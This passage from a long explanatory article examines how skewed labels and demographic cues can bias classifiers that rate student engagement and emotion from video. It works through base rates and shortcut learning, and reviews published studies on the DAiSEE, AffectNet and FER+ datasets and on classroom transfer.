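The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the student's appearance is among disengaged students as among engaged ones. If 6 per cent of clips are disengaged, as in DAiSEE, the odds of disengagement before seeing a clip are 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064. If a blank gaze is five times as common among disengaged students, seeing one raises the odds to 0.32, a probability of 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24 per cent. In a dataset with equal numbers of engaged and disengaged clips, the probability after seeing the same gaze would be about 83 per cent.

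At a base rate of 6 per cent, the appearance would have to be about 16 times as common among disengaged students as among engaged ones before the program assigned disengagement a probability above one half. In DAiSEE, "high" clips outnumber "very low" ones by more than 70 to 1, so the program will assign "very low" a higher probability than "high" only if the clip's appearance is more than 70 times as common among "very low" clips as among "high" ones.

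Rare labels also appear only occasionally during training. A network adjusts its weights after each small batch of clips, and *Affect-driven Ordinal Engagement Measurement from Video* (2021) notes that many batches from DAiSEE contain no low-engagement clips. *Class-attention Video Transformer for Engagement Intensity Prediction* (2022) counts 34 "very low" and 213 "low" clips among the 5,358 in the training set. With random batches of 16, the size Li used, about 47 per cent of batches would have no clip from either group, and about 90 per cent would have no "very low" clip. These batches push the network towards higher ratings.

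### Different base rates for different groups

Suppose a course has two groups of equal size, and observers labelled 3 per cent of group A's clips and 9 per cent of group B's as disengaged, so the overall base rate is still 6 per cent. One student from each group shows the same blank gaze. In both groups, this gaze is five times as common among disengaged students as among engaged ones. The program flags any student whose probability of disengagement is above 20 per cent.

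| What the picture reveals about the student's group | Base rate the program applies | Probability of disengagement | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 24% | Yes |
| Certainly group A | 3% | 13% | No |
| Certainly group B | 9% | 33% | Yes |
| Group A, with 80% confidence | 4.2% | 18% | No |
| Group B, with 80% confidence | 7.8% | 30% | Yes |

A program that can't tell the groups apart flags both students, but one that can tell them apart flags only the student from group B, although the two behaved identically. The last two rows show that the group cue doesn't have to be reliable. If long hair, for example, correctly indicates the group four times out of five, the two students still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. A student from group B whose hair suggests group A would be treated as a member of group A.

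If the base rates are real, the program that uses group membership makes better predictions on average, so training favours it. It still gives a student from group A less help than a student from group B who behaves the same way. If the rates come from observers who were harsher on group B, the program applies their prejudice to every new student.

Reporting only the most probable label can also widen a gap. By the earlier estimate, about 58 per cent of women's clips and 39 per cent of men's in DAiSEE have the top engagement label. A classifier given only gender would rate every woman "very high" and every man "high", widening the gap at the top level from 19 percentage points to 100. The classifier that Thiering and colleagues trained had a gap of 20 points at that level, about the same as the one in the labels.

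Demographic skew does harm in a different way, by leading a classifier to apply the majority's pattern to a minority. Suppose that 100 training clips show a student looking down. Eighty are of a majority group, and observers labelled 60 of these disengaged. The other 20 are of a minority who take notes on paper, and observers labelled 4 of these disengaged. A network that can't tell the groups apart learns that 64 per cent of such clips are disengaged, so it labels them all disengaged. That is wrong for 20 of the majority's 80 clips and 16 of the minority's 20. A network that could recognise the minority would get only 4 of that group's clips wrong.

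Information about the group therefore helps the minority here, whereas in the first example it left group A with one fewer flag. If both groups show disengagement in the same way, a shortage of minority clips should do less harm, because what the network learns from one group also applies to the other.

### How a network infers the group

Deleting gender from the data doesn't prevent any of this, because gender is usually visible in the image. Thiering's classifier received only images. It was also tested on a subset of 168 images with equal numbers for each combination of gender and engagement level, so that gender and label were unrelated, and it still rated men as less engaged on average. The subset was small, and the validation set it came from has only 23 "very low" clips, so some of the 42 images at that level must be repeats or come from the same clip.

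The standard example of such a shortcut comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that includes very few blond men. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), models trained on it to recognise blond hair typically learn to use gender, since "man" is a good predictor of "not blond". *SpurLens* (2025) notes that such classifiers are often less than 50 per cent accurate on blond men. Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, classified more than 96 per cent of them correctly without any training on the task. Hair colour is visible in the photograph, so the failure came from the training data and not from the difficulty of the task. Engagement is much harder to see, so a network is more likely to rely on a shortcut to recognise it.

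Several cues can reveal a person's group, and removing one leaves the rest. Sarridis et al. (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, note that hair, cosmetics, skin texture, facial hair, age, gender presentation and recording conditions often occur together in collections of face images. Cropping an image to the face would remove most of the background but few of these cues.

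Classifiers can also pick up gender cues from the background. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) describes classifiers that predicted gender from only the colours, lighting, background or objects in a photograph. Objects worked best, while lighting was nearly useless in three of the four collections. Some participants in DAiSEE and EngageWild recorded themselves in dorm or hostel rooms. If men's and women's hostels have different furniture or wall colours, the room could reveal gender even when the face is in shadow.

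To find the cues their classifier used, Thiering and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most affected its predictions. At the top two levels, the regions differed slightly between men and women, which the researchers think could reflect hairstyle, posture or facial anatomy. At the bottom two, they suspect the classifier was responding to backgrounds. The maps are low-resolution averages over many images, so they can't show which cue the classifier used. The maps might also differ by gender only because men and women sat differently in the frame.

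The same researchers also trained gender classifiers. One trained only on DAiSEE was right about 60 per cent of the time on new people, while always guessing "man" would be right about 70 per cent of the time if the validation set has the same gender ratio as the whole dataset. Another, trained on more than 38,000 photographs from elsewhere, reached 81 per cent. DAiSEE probably has too few people to teach a network what distinguishes men from women in general. An engagement classifier is more likely to learn that distinction from pretraining on a bigger collection, and then to learn from DAiSEE which gender has the higher ratings.

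Networks also retain information about gender when they are not trained to recognise it. *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2019) found that networks trained only to recognise emotion generally encoded the speaker's gender, more so when they combined inputs such as sound and text. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, report that features from large pretrained video networks reveal gender, skin colour and clothing. They add that researchers have studied such biases less in video than in still images.

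Replacing the face with measurements of gaze or head pose may weaken demographic cues but doesn't necessarily remove them. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict gender from the output of networks that identify people by their eye movements. Their best accuracy was 78 per cent, on a dataset of 322 people. The lowest of their six gaze results was 57 per cent, on a dataset where 55 of the 96 participants were men, so always guessing "man" would have done as well. Training a network to tell individuals apart favours keeping personal traits, and a network trained on engagement might keep fewer.

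### Why accuracy hides the problem

A program that rates every student's engagement "high" is right for 49 per cent of DAiSEE's clips. Its accuracy is also 49 per cent on the test set (882 of 1,784 clips) but 57 per cent on the validation set (813 of 1,429), going by the counts in *Class-attention Video Transformer for Engagement Intensity Prediction*. Thiering's classifier reached 54.9 per cent before any correction for bias, and Thiering and colleagues seem to have measured this on the validation set. If so, their classifier was slightly less accurate than a program that ignores the video.

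The same thing happens with other affective states. Li compared eleven models on DAiSEE, and the one with the highest average accuracy, VideoSwinEmotion, found only 10.9 per cent of clips labelled as showing any confusion and 14.8 per cent of those showing any frustration. Its accuracy for confusion was 68.9 per cent. Li's figures imply that about 31 per cent of the test clips show some confusion, so always answering "not confused" would score about 69.3 per cent. Li calls average accuracy "a misleading proxy" on this dataset, and admits choosing this model for a classroom trial because of its accuracy, before making the comparison.

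In Li's results, VideoSwinEmotion flagged 10.9 per cent of the confused clips and 5.5 per cent of the others, so a flag was only about twice as common when the student was confused. For frustration the ratio was about 2.6. The worked example's likelihood ratio of five is therefore too high, at least for these two states. A ratio of two raises the probability from a base rate of 6 per cent to only 11 per cent. When the visible evidence is this weak, the final probability depends mostly on the base rate, and therefore on whatever the picture reveals about the student's group.

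Using demographic group as a shortcut can raise a classifier's test accuracy. Researchers usually take their test clips from the same recordings as their training clips, so both tend to have the same group-label skew. If women have higher labels in both, a network that learns to rate women higher will get more test labels right. The shortcut lowers accuracy only when the test data lack the skew.

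### Experiments that skew the data on purpose

Real datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one kind of skew, so Iris Dominguez-Catena and her co-authors trained networks on altered versions of the same face photo datasets. They estimated each person's gender and ethnicity with FairFace and tested the networks on photos not used in training.

*Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) compared networks trained on balanced and unbalanced subsets of AffectNet. It measured the gender gap as the proportion by which recall for the worse-recognised gender fell short of recall for the other, averaged over the emotions. The gap was 0.157 for a network trained on about 102,000 images with the original skew, and 0.091 for one trained on about 118,000 images with equal numbers of men and women for every emotion. AffectNet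 already has about as many women as men overall, so the improvement must come mainly from balancing gender within each emotion.

Balancing ethnicity in the same way didn't help. The gap was 0.284 with unbalanced images and 0.297 with a similar number of balanced ones, and accuracy fell from 48.4 to 45.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that image quality may differ between ethnic groups or that the groups may express emotions differently. The test may also have been too noisy to detect an improvement. Only about 1.4 per cent of AffectNet's training faces are Southeast Asian, according to FairFace. If the 4,000 test photographs have the same mix, about 57 show Southeast Asian faces, or about seven for each of the eight emotions.

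Two later studies changed the gender mix for one emotion at a time. Both began with equal numbers of men and women for every emotion, then replaced some of the women with men or some of the men with women, keeping the size of the training set and the share of each emotion the same. The table shows the recall for angry women minus the recall for angry men, in percentage points. The FER+ column comes from *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, by Dominguez-Catena et al., and the AffectNet column from *Less can be more*, by Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024). A dash marks a figure that the study doesn't give.

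| Change to the balanced training set | FER+, about 9,500 images | AffectNet, about 117,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | — |
| Men replace all the angry women | −29 | −44 |
| Women replace all the angry men | +20 | +47 |
| Men replace all the women, for every emotion | — | −24 |

In the AffectNet experiment, replacing the 3,481 angry women with men opened a gap of 44 points, while replacing all of the roughly 58,700 women opened a gap of only 24. A network trained on no women could apply what it had learned from angry men to women's faces, but one trained on more than 55,000 women, none of them angry, could learn that a woman's face meant some other emotion.

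The FER+ network still recognised 52 per cent of angry women, although the base rate of anger among women in its training data was zero. Under Bayes' rule, that base rate would rule out anger whatever the face looks like, but networks don't apply the rule exactly. This one had learned what angry faces look like from the men, and it may not have identified gender reliably.

The gaps come mostly from lower recall for the missing gender. In the AffectNet experiment, recall for angry women fell by up to 40 points, while recall for angry men rose by less than 10. The effect was larger for neutral faces, where the gap ranged from 69 points in favour of men to 76 in favour of women. Changing the gender mix of neutral or happy faces, the two most common labels, also shifted the gap for other emotions by up to 20 points. The researchers suggest that a network that has learned not to label women as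 happy gives their faces other labels more often, and so recognises more of their other emotions.

The studies disagree about whether a small skew matters. With FER+, the gap for angry faces stayed close to its starting level as long as women made up about 44 to 56 per cent of them. For happy faces, the range was about 38 to 62 per cent. In the original FER+, women make up 36 per cent of angry faces, which is outside the range, and 61 per cent of happy faces, which is just inside it. The AffectNet study, which used twelve times as many images, found no safe range and suggests that dataset size may explain the difference. The FER+ results also varied by several points between training runs, so small effects would have been hard to see. Neither range can be assumed to be safe for other data.

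*Biased Heritage* is the most systematic of these studies. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues made 66 training sets from AffectNet, using three patterns of skew at eleven strengths each, for gender and for ethnicity. They trained a network on each set three times, which gave 198 dataset-model pairs, and calculated rank correlations between the skew in the data and the bias in the models. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

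Group-label skew, measured with Cramér's V, had correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with the measures of model bias, while the correlations for demographic skew were weaker than 0.15. This difference is partly due to the study's design. The researchers had introduced group-label skew into two thirds of the training sets. These sets produced the most biased models even though their overall mix of people was fairly even, so demographic skew could hardly correlate with model bias across the whole collection. Among the sets in which only demographic skew varied, its correlation with one measure of model bias reached 0.83. Demographic skew therefore does bias the model, but less than group-label skew does.

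The 2022 AffectNet study found a larger effect of demographic skew on its own measure. Networks trained only on men or only on women had gender gaps of 0.185 and 0.242, at least twice the balanced network's 0.091, although all three had an accuracy of 50 to 52 per cent. *Less can be more* reports an average difference in recall of only 6 or 7 points when one gender is missing. The 2022 measure adds up differences in opposite directions, which cancel out in a plain average. The 2022 networks were also trained from scratch, while those in the later AffectNet studies were pretrained on a large general collection of images, which may have helped them generalise from one gender to the other.

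*Biased Heritage* also found that skewing angry and sad faces in opposite directions generally biased the models more than skewing happy faces alone, even though the first kind of dataset was less skewed as measured by Cramér's V. DAiSEE has a similar pattern, with women overrepresented at "very high" engagement and men at "high". The skewed models were also less accurate, with error rates up to 5 per cent higher than with balanced data. But the test photographs were much less skewed than the most altered training sets. If they had been skewed in the same way, the shortcut might have raised accuracy.

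### From web photographs to engagement video

These experiments changed the mix of people and kept almost everything else the same, so they are good evidence that group-label skew alone can make a network treat two groups differently. The mechanism is not specific to emotions or still images, but the size of the effect in engagement video is much less certain. The extreme cases, in which one gender never has a given label, are far more skewed than any of the engagement datasets. Skewing the happy faces in AffectNet raised Cramér's V to as much as 0.56, compared with about 0.18 for gender in DAiSEE.

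Skew probably has a larger effect in engagement data than in emotion data, because the visible evidence for engagement is weaker. A smile is a strong sign that someone belongs in the "happy" category, so a network can recognise it with little use of gender. The difference between "high" and "very high" engagement is subtle, so a group cue such as gender can improve the network's predictions more during training. Video could reduce the effect, because a student's movements over ten seconds provide evidence that a photograph lacks, but those movements can also give clues to who the student is.

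The finding that demographic skew matters less may not carry over to engagement data. A network trained on 117,000 web photographs of men is exposed to a great variety of faces, rooms and lighting, which helps it generalise to women. DAiSEE has only 80 men and 32 women, including those in the test set. A network trained on so few people can memorise individual faces and rooms, and what it learns from them may not hold for other students of either gender. The web photographs also have no equivalent of setting skew.

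The experiments didn't test the effect of biased labellers either. They changed which people appear under each label, but treated the labels as correct in both training and testing. If AffectNet's labellers were biased towards calling women happy, as Chen and Joo concluded, the gap in recall would understate the bias.

On the datasets its developers tested, FairFace identified gender correctly at least 92 per cent of the time, but its accuracy for ethnicity was only about 75 per cent in the worst case. A training set that is balanced according to FairFace may therefore still be skewed, especially by ethnicity. This would make balancing look less useful than it is, and may help explain why it failed for ethnicity in the 2022 study.

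Researchers could repeat the experiments with engagement video, but only for the highest engagement levels. DAiSEE has thousands of "high" and "very high" clips, so they could remove some women's or men's clips from one level and retrain the classifier, though each version would still show the same few people. The 34 "very low" training clips are too few to vary the gender mix.

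## Do engagement classifiers work on students unlike those they were trained on?

Few researchers have tested this directly, but the answer seems to depend on how much the new students differ from the training students in location as well as appearance. Video classifiers trained on some pupils in a school did about as well on schoolmates of another gender or ethnicity. Classifiers generally did worse when the new students also came from another place.

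### From one college to another

Whitehill and colleagues trained classifiers on the 26 African-American students in their iPad recordings and tested them, without retraining, on the eight Asian-American and Caucasian-American students in California. Each classifier had to separate frames at one of four engagement levels from all other frames, and the researchers averaged the four AUCs. They also tested each classifier on African-American students left out of its training set.

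| What the classifier measures | AUC, new African-American students | AUC, California students | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and wrinkles (Gabor filters) | 0.729 | 0.691 | 0.038 |
| Facial movements and head pose | 0.714 | 0.646 | 0.068 |
| Differences in brightness between patches of the face (box filters) | 0.728 | 0.594 | 0.134 |

Within the original group, the three classifiers performed almost equally well, and all were slightly better than a typical human labeller (0.696). A developer could not have predicted from those results that one of them would lose more than half of its advantage over guessing in California. Whitehill and colleagues suspect that the box-filter classifier had overfitted, because it had about 5.4 million possible features, compared with about 92,000 for the Gabor filters. The result for the classifier that used facial movements is more surprising, because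 its measurements came from software trained on hundreds or thousands of other people, which should have made them less dependent on who was in the iPad recordings. The researchers suggest that the link between head pose and engagement differed between the two sites.

The average over the four levels understates how much the Gabor classifier's performance fell on the new group. Its AUC for distinguishing the most engaged frames from the least engaged fell from 0.928 in the original group to 0.798 in California, so its chance of ranking such a pair incorrectly rose from 7 to 20 per cent. The researchers also combined the Gabor classifiers into a system that chose one of the four levels. Of the frames that labellers had rated "nominally engaged", the second level, the system rated 8 per cent "very engaged" in the original group and 26 per cent in California, so a teacher relying on it would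 have missed more of the barely engaged students there.

Label skew can't explain much of the classifier's worse performance on the California students, since the labellers gave the two groups similar mixes of engagement levels. The top level made up 38 per cent of frames in one group and 44 per cent in the other. But the groups differed in more than ethnicity. The site and game settings changed, and six of the 26 African-American students played beside a human trainer, while all eight California students played alone. The researchers also had too few California students to train a classifier on them and test it on the African-American students, so they couldn't rule out that those eight were harder for any classifier to read.

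### What eight people can show

The California test used 16,711 frames, and treating them as independent would give a standard error below 0.01 for an AUC such as the one for the lowest level. The uncertainty that matters comes from having eight people. If each group's result is roughly an average of one AUC per student, the standard error of the gap between two groups is

SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

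where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students and s is the standard deviation of the AUC from student to student. Whitehill and colleagues don't report s, but Sümer and colleagues tested their classroom classifiers on one student at a time, and the spreads they give run from 0.03 to 0.09. Taking 0.05 and 0.09 as a lower and a higher estimate, the 95 per cent margins are as follows.

| Students in each group | Margin if s = 0.05 | Margin if s = 0.09 |
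|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | ±0.05 | ±0.09 |
| 8 and 26 | ±0.04 | ±0.07 |

The Gabor classifier's drop of 0.038 is within both margins for 8 and 26 students, so it could be chance. The box-filter classifier's drop of 0.134 is well outside both, and the remaining drop, 0.068, falls between them. Some classifiers therefore probably lost accuracy in California, but the Gabor classifier, which was the best, may not have. Its true loss could also be 0.08 or more, so the small drop doesn't show that it transferred well.

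One unusual student can also produce the whole gap. If seven of the eight students were as easy to classify as the original group and the eighth had an AUC 0.30 lower, the average would fall by 0.038. Differences that large between individuals are plausible. When Sümer and colleagues adapted their classifiers to each student with 60 labelled seconds of that student's video, AUC rose by between 0.03 and 0.29, with an average gain of 0.084. Some of this gain may come from learning where the student sat, but the results suggest that a general classifier fits some people much worse than others for reasons that have little to do with demographic group.

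Researchers would need 16 students in each group if the standard deviation (s) is 0.05, or 51 if it is 0.09, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05. EngageNet's whole test set has 26 people.

### Training on half a school

Bosch and colleagues had physics-game data from 137 pupils at one school, so they could train on either of two demographic groups and test on the other. They trained detectors for each affective state on two thirds of the pupils in one group, then tested them on the remaining third and on a third of the other group. They repeated this 150 times with different random choices of pupils, and discarded some of the larger group's data so that both training sets were the same size. Pupils reported their own gender. Two researchers judged ethnicity from the videos, with a third settling disagreements, and sorted pupils only into Caucasian (57 per cent) and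 everyone else, because no other group was big enough to analyse separately.

On average, the detectors did slightly better on the group they weren't trained on. Across five affective states, detectors trained on one ethnic group had an average AUC of 0.722 on the other group and about 0.706 on the same group. For gender, the averages were 0.730 and 0.724.

The researchers had expected detectors to lose accuracy on a different group, and they attribute the gains to base rates. Accuracy tended to be higher when a state was more common in the training group than in the test group. Confusion made up 2.8 per cent of observations of Caucasian pupils and 1.5 per cent of observations of non-Caucasian pupils, and a confusion detector trained on Caucasian pupils had an AUC of 0.673 on other Caucasian pupils but 0.766 on non-Caucasian ones. Delight was more common among non-Caucasian pupils, and a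 delight detector trained on them had an AUC of 0.927 on Caucasian pupils but 0.840 on their own group. The pattern holds in eight of the ten comparisons possible from the published figures, but not for frustration across ethnicity or engagement across gender.

This explanation is incomplete. Each comparison keeps the training group the same and changes only the test group, and the expected value of an AUC doesn't depend on how rare the state is among the people tested. Rarity in the test group does make the AUC noisier. At 1.5 per cent, there were only about eleven observations of confusion among the non-Caucasian pupils, and each random third would contain about four. With eleven cases, an AUC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.08, almost as large as the gain of 0.093. Repeating the test 150 times averages out the variation between random splits but reuses the same eleven cases.

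Base rates could also matter because a higher rate gives a detector more examples to learn from. Confusion detectors tested on boys had an AUC of 0.775 when trained on girls and 0.659 when trained on other boys. At the published rates, there were about 31 observations of confusion in girls and eight in boys, so the detector trained on girls may have done better because it had more examples of confusion.

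Engagement and frustration are much commoner and give a steadier picture.

| State | Pupils tested | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Girls | 0.666 | 0.656 |
| Engagement | Boys | 0.679 | 0.688 |
| Engagement | Perceived as Caucasian | 0.663 | 0.653 |
| Engagement | Perceived as non-Caucasian | 0.721 | 0.697 |
| Frustration | Girls | 0.612 | 0.621 |
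| Frustration | Boys | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| Frustration | Perceived as Caucasian | 0.620 | 0.626 |
| Frustration | Perceived as non-Caucasian | 0.692 | 0.673 |

Changing the training group moved the AUC by at most 0.024, and changing the test group often moved it by more. The AUC for frustration was 0.06 to 0.09 lower for girls than for boys, even when the detectors were trained only on girls. This gap would matter to a teacher, because the observers recorded frustration more than twice as often in girls. However, the data contain only about 54 observations of frustrated boys, so the standard error of the gap is at least 0.05, and the gap may be due to chance.

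The encouraging averages have two limits. A detector trained only on girls can't learn that girls are frustrated more often than boys, so this design tests whether expressions transfer between groups but can't reveal a shortcut that comes from group-label skew. AUC is also a poor guide to how often a flag would be correct. Across the whole class, the frustration detector flagged 59 per cent of frustrated observations and 37 per cent of the others. If those rates were the same for both genders, about 25 per cent of the flags on girls and 11 per cent of those on boys would be correct.

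### Students whose faces the software can't find

All these results leave out the 34 per cent of observations in which Bosch's software could not register a face. Bosch and colleagues don't break these losses down by gender or ethnic group. Engagement made up 77.6 per cent of the 1,767 observations, but 74.7 per cent of the 1,228 that the engagement detector could use. The detector could therefore use about 67 per cent of observations of engaged pupils and 78 per cent of the rest, so the missing observations weren't mainly of inattentive pupils. Some pupils may have been leaning towards the screen or resting their chin on a hand.

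Clips dropped because the software found no face can also come disproportionately from some groups of students. Whitehill and colleagues mention that face detectors of the time often had trouble with dark skin, and poor light in one corner of a room would make this worse. A fairness test on the remaining clips wouldn't show the difference. Suppose the software finds a face in 80 per cent of one group's clips and 50 per cent of another's, and the classifier then identifies 60 per cent of the disengaged clips with a detected face in each group. The published recall would be 60 per cent for both groups, but in the classroom the system would find 48 per cent of the first group's disengaged clips and 30 per cent of the second's.

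Face-analysis software fails on many more faces in ordinary classrooms, where the camera is further away. In the German school lessons that Sümer and colleagues filmed, students sat between two and ten metres from the cameras, and OpenFace could process only about 30 to 40 per cent of a student's face images with high confidence. The researchers switched to networks that don't need precisely located landmarks, but they had already reduced 128 participants to 15, choosing students who appeared in several recordings and were easy to see. Their results therefore describe students whose faces were clearly visible, while a classifier in use would also have to handle students whose faces are blocked by others.

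### Other days, rooms and cameras

Within one school, a gap of a day or two between training and testing makes little difference. When Bosch and colleagues trained on one day and tested different pupils on the other, the average AUC was 0.627, compared with 0.640 within a day. Testing on class periods left out of training lowered the average from 0.687 to 0.668. These pupils were all playing the same game in the same computer room, where little varied except the light.

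Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025) at Vanderbilt University tested the effects of larger changes on models that estimate valence and arousal (pleasantness and activation) instead of engagement. In *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings*, they found that camera angle, lighting, resolution and skin tone all significantly affected the estimates in three learning environments. They point out that such models usually learn from the faces of adults in controlled conditions.

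In the group's later, more detailed study, *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?*, Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) recorded 69 pupils aged 11 to 18. Laptop cameras filmed 25 pupils playing an ecology game in small groups and 24 working in pairs on a science task. Four cameras filmed the other 20 as they moved around a room acting out scientific processes. The researchers ran two research models, EmoNet and HSEmotion, and a commercial one, iMotions, on about 55,000 frames. EmoNet had the smallest mean absolute error for valence, 0.21, and iMotions the largest, 0.28. Valence runs from −1 to 1, so these errors are between a tenth and a seventh of the scale.

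To separate the causes, the researchers compared 7,430 pairs of images that differed in one factor at a time. They report the size of each effect as Cohen's d, a difference divided by the standard deviation, and conventionally anything above 0.8 counts as large. Averaged over the three models, d was 1.07 for lighting, 1.04 for camera angle, 0.92 for skin tone and 0.76 for resolution. However, the researchers ignored the direction of each change, measuring only its size. If they then divided the average change by its own standard deviation, random jitter alone would give a d of about 1.3. The figures are good evidence that the estimates are unstable, but they don't show that poor light makes pupils look, say, sadder or calmer.

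The comparison by skin tone does have a direction. The researchers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from type I (very fair) to type VI (very dark).

| Model | Valence error, type I | Valence error, type VI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 0.179 | 0.230 | 28% |
| HSEmotion | 0.211 | 0.262 | 24% |
| iMotions | 0.240 | 0.312 | 30% |

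The error rose at every step from skin type I to VI in all three models. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also rose at every step and roughly doubled overall. A steady rise is harder to put down to chance than a single gap between two groups. But the three models rated the same pupils, so their results aren't independent, and there were only 69 pupils, an average of fewer than twelve per skin type. The researchers also found that the models were less stable in sessions where pupils moved around. If the darkest-skinned pupils happened to be in the session with the most movement, part of the skin-tone gap would be due to the session instead.

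*Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis* (Ashwin and Biswas, 2024) compared iMotions and HSEmotion on video of pupils learning science in two settings. Ashwin and Biswas inspected misclassified frames by hand to separate real errors from cases such as a hand covering the face. According to a later review, errors were more common for pupils with darker skin. One setting had 41 pupils, and a quarter of the participants were Black, which would be about ten of the 41.

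These models classify emotion, and an engagement classifier built on their output would inherit their errors. Their output may also be of little use for detecting engagement. Anindho, Venkatesha and Blanchard (2026), in *Evaluating Web-trained Facial Expression Recognition in Collaborative Problem-Solving*, ran models trained on web photographs on about 500,000 frames of 27 students working in groups of three on a task with weights. The models most often labelled the students "neutral", whichever learning-related emotion was present. Bosch and colleagues likewise found that engaged pupils' faces were mostly neutral.

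Sümer and colleagues trained separate classifiers for grades 8 and 12 because they expected students of different ages to show engagement differently, but they did not test either classifier on the other grade. Their best AUC was 0.62 for grade 8 and 0.72 for grade 12. In grade 8, the observers' labels had a modest correlation (0.34) with the engagement that students reported after the lesson. In grade 12 the correlation was −0.07, so the classifier did better on the older students even though its labels had almost no correlation with the engagement those students reported. The older students may have learned to look attentive.

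Training on one public engagement dataset and testing on another would combine all these changes, but differences in labelling make the results hard to interpret. DAiSEE's labellers gave the top level to 45 per cent of clips, and CMOSE's gave it to 10 per cent. If a classifier trained on DAiSEE ranked every CMOSE clip correctly but kept assigning levels in DAiSEE's proportions, it would agree with CMOSE's labels on about 48 per cent of clips. Giving every clip the third level would score 69 per cent. Low accuracy in such a test therefore doesn't show that the classifier misread the new faces. Researchers would need to report AUC or a rank correlation, or have one team relabel clips from both datasets. Whitehill's test avoids most of this problem because the labellers followed the same instructions for both groups of students.

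### Detectors that use clicks instead of faces

Some detectors of boredom, confusion and similar states use no video. They work from the log of what a student does in learning software, such as how long an answer takes and how often the student asks for a hint. Skin tone and lighting can't affect them, and they still work when a student turns away from the camera. Bosch and colleagues built a set of them for the physics game as a fallback. Their average AUC was only 0.569, compared with 0.668 for the video detectors. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.637 and covered 98 per cent of observations, compared with 65 per cent for video alone.

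Detectors that don't use faces can also fail to transfer to new groups of students. Bosch and colleagues report that Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014) trained log-based detectors on urban, suburban and rural students in the United States. Detectors trained on all three groups together had an average AUC of 0.65, while those trained on one group and tested on another averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing. Students in different schools may use the same software in different ways. For example, a long pause might mean that a student is confused in one class but that the teacher is explaining something in another.

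This is a much worse result than Bosch's video detectors had across ethnicity or gender, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Bosch's groups shared a school, a teacher's rules and a set of computers, while Ocumpaugh's groups presumably differed in most of these. The comparison therefore can't show whether video detectors transfer better than click-based ones, but it suggests that a developer who has tested a detector on both genders in one school still knows little about how well it will work in another.

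*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) examined bias across groups based on how students described themselves. It used logs from MATHia, a maths program for schools, in a small city in the north-eastern United States. Pupils answered the question "Who am I?" up to twenty times, and the researchers grouped the answers. Some matched the usual categories, such as "boy", "girl" or a West African nationality. Others described the pupil as a learner, for example "good at math". The analysis covered 95 pupils and detectors for four affective states, with overall AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74.

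The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. Its AUC was 0.55 for the West African pupils and 0.66 for pupils who named another background. The boredom detector had a lower AUC for pupils with a positive view of themselves as learners (0.56) than for those who did not mention such a view (0.72). The researchers conclude that learner identity produced more variation than gender or race.

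The groups are too small to support that ranking. Thirteen pupils identified as boys and 21 as girls. Observers recorded about five affective states per pupil, and 13 per cent of these were confusion, so the AUC is based on about nine cases of confusion for boys and 14 for girls. The standard error of the gap between the two AUCs is about 0.13, which is larger than the gap. The AUC of 0.94 for frustration among the ten pupils with a negative view of themselves as learners probably depends on two or three observations. Nasiar and colleagues flagged the 16 of their 56 AUC comparisons that had a gap of at least 0.1, but with groups this small, many such gaps would appear by chance. They describe these gaps as signals for further testing, not definitive evidence of bias.

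### General vision-language models

Vision-language models can avoid some of these problems because they need no training on engagement labels. Such a model can't have learned that women in DAiSEE have higher labels than men unless DAiSEE was in its training data. However, it carries over whatever associations exist in the enormous collection of images and text it was trained on.

Researchers are still testing how well vision-language models rate engagement without task-specific training. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, billed as the first systematic benchmark of its kind, examines how much the ratings depend on the wording of the prompt and whether they hold up across datasets. A system by Abdelkawy and colleagues, in the CVF workshop proceedings *Computer Vision × Education* (2026), splits the task between two models. A vision-language model identifies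 a student's actions, and a language model classifies the sequence, taking classmates' behaviour into account. This could keep the system from misclassifying a student who looks down to write when everyone else is writing too.

Comparisons of these models' engagement ratings by gender, ethnicity or age are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns emotion. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tested vision-language models of several sizes on AffectNet photographs that people had labeled for visible teeth, and the models' performance shifted consistently depending on whether teeth showed. GPT-4o, the best performer of those tested, relied heavily on features such as eyebrow position. Groups of students could therefore get different ratings for the same state if they differ in how often they smile with their mouths open, or in whether a fringe or headscarf covers their eyebrows. These results don't show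 how large the difference would be for engagement.

Researchers could easily test for a gender gap with a model that needs no training, because they could compare all 80 men and 32 women in DAiSEE instead of the few in its test set. If results varied from student to student as much as Sümer and colleagues found, the margin of error on a gender gap in AUC would be between ±0.02 and ±0.04. The comparison would still assume that the crowd workers' labels are correct.

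## How unequal is emotion recognition from faces across race, gender and age?

Many developers build engagement classifiers on networks that already recognise facial expressions, so any bias in those networks can carry over to the engagement scores. One model that researchers have audited for racial bias comes from a paper on classifying students' emotions and engagement with a single network. Emotion researchers also have hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs, so they can compare groups that barely appear in engagement datasets.

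### Accuracy and fairness in seven models

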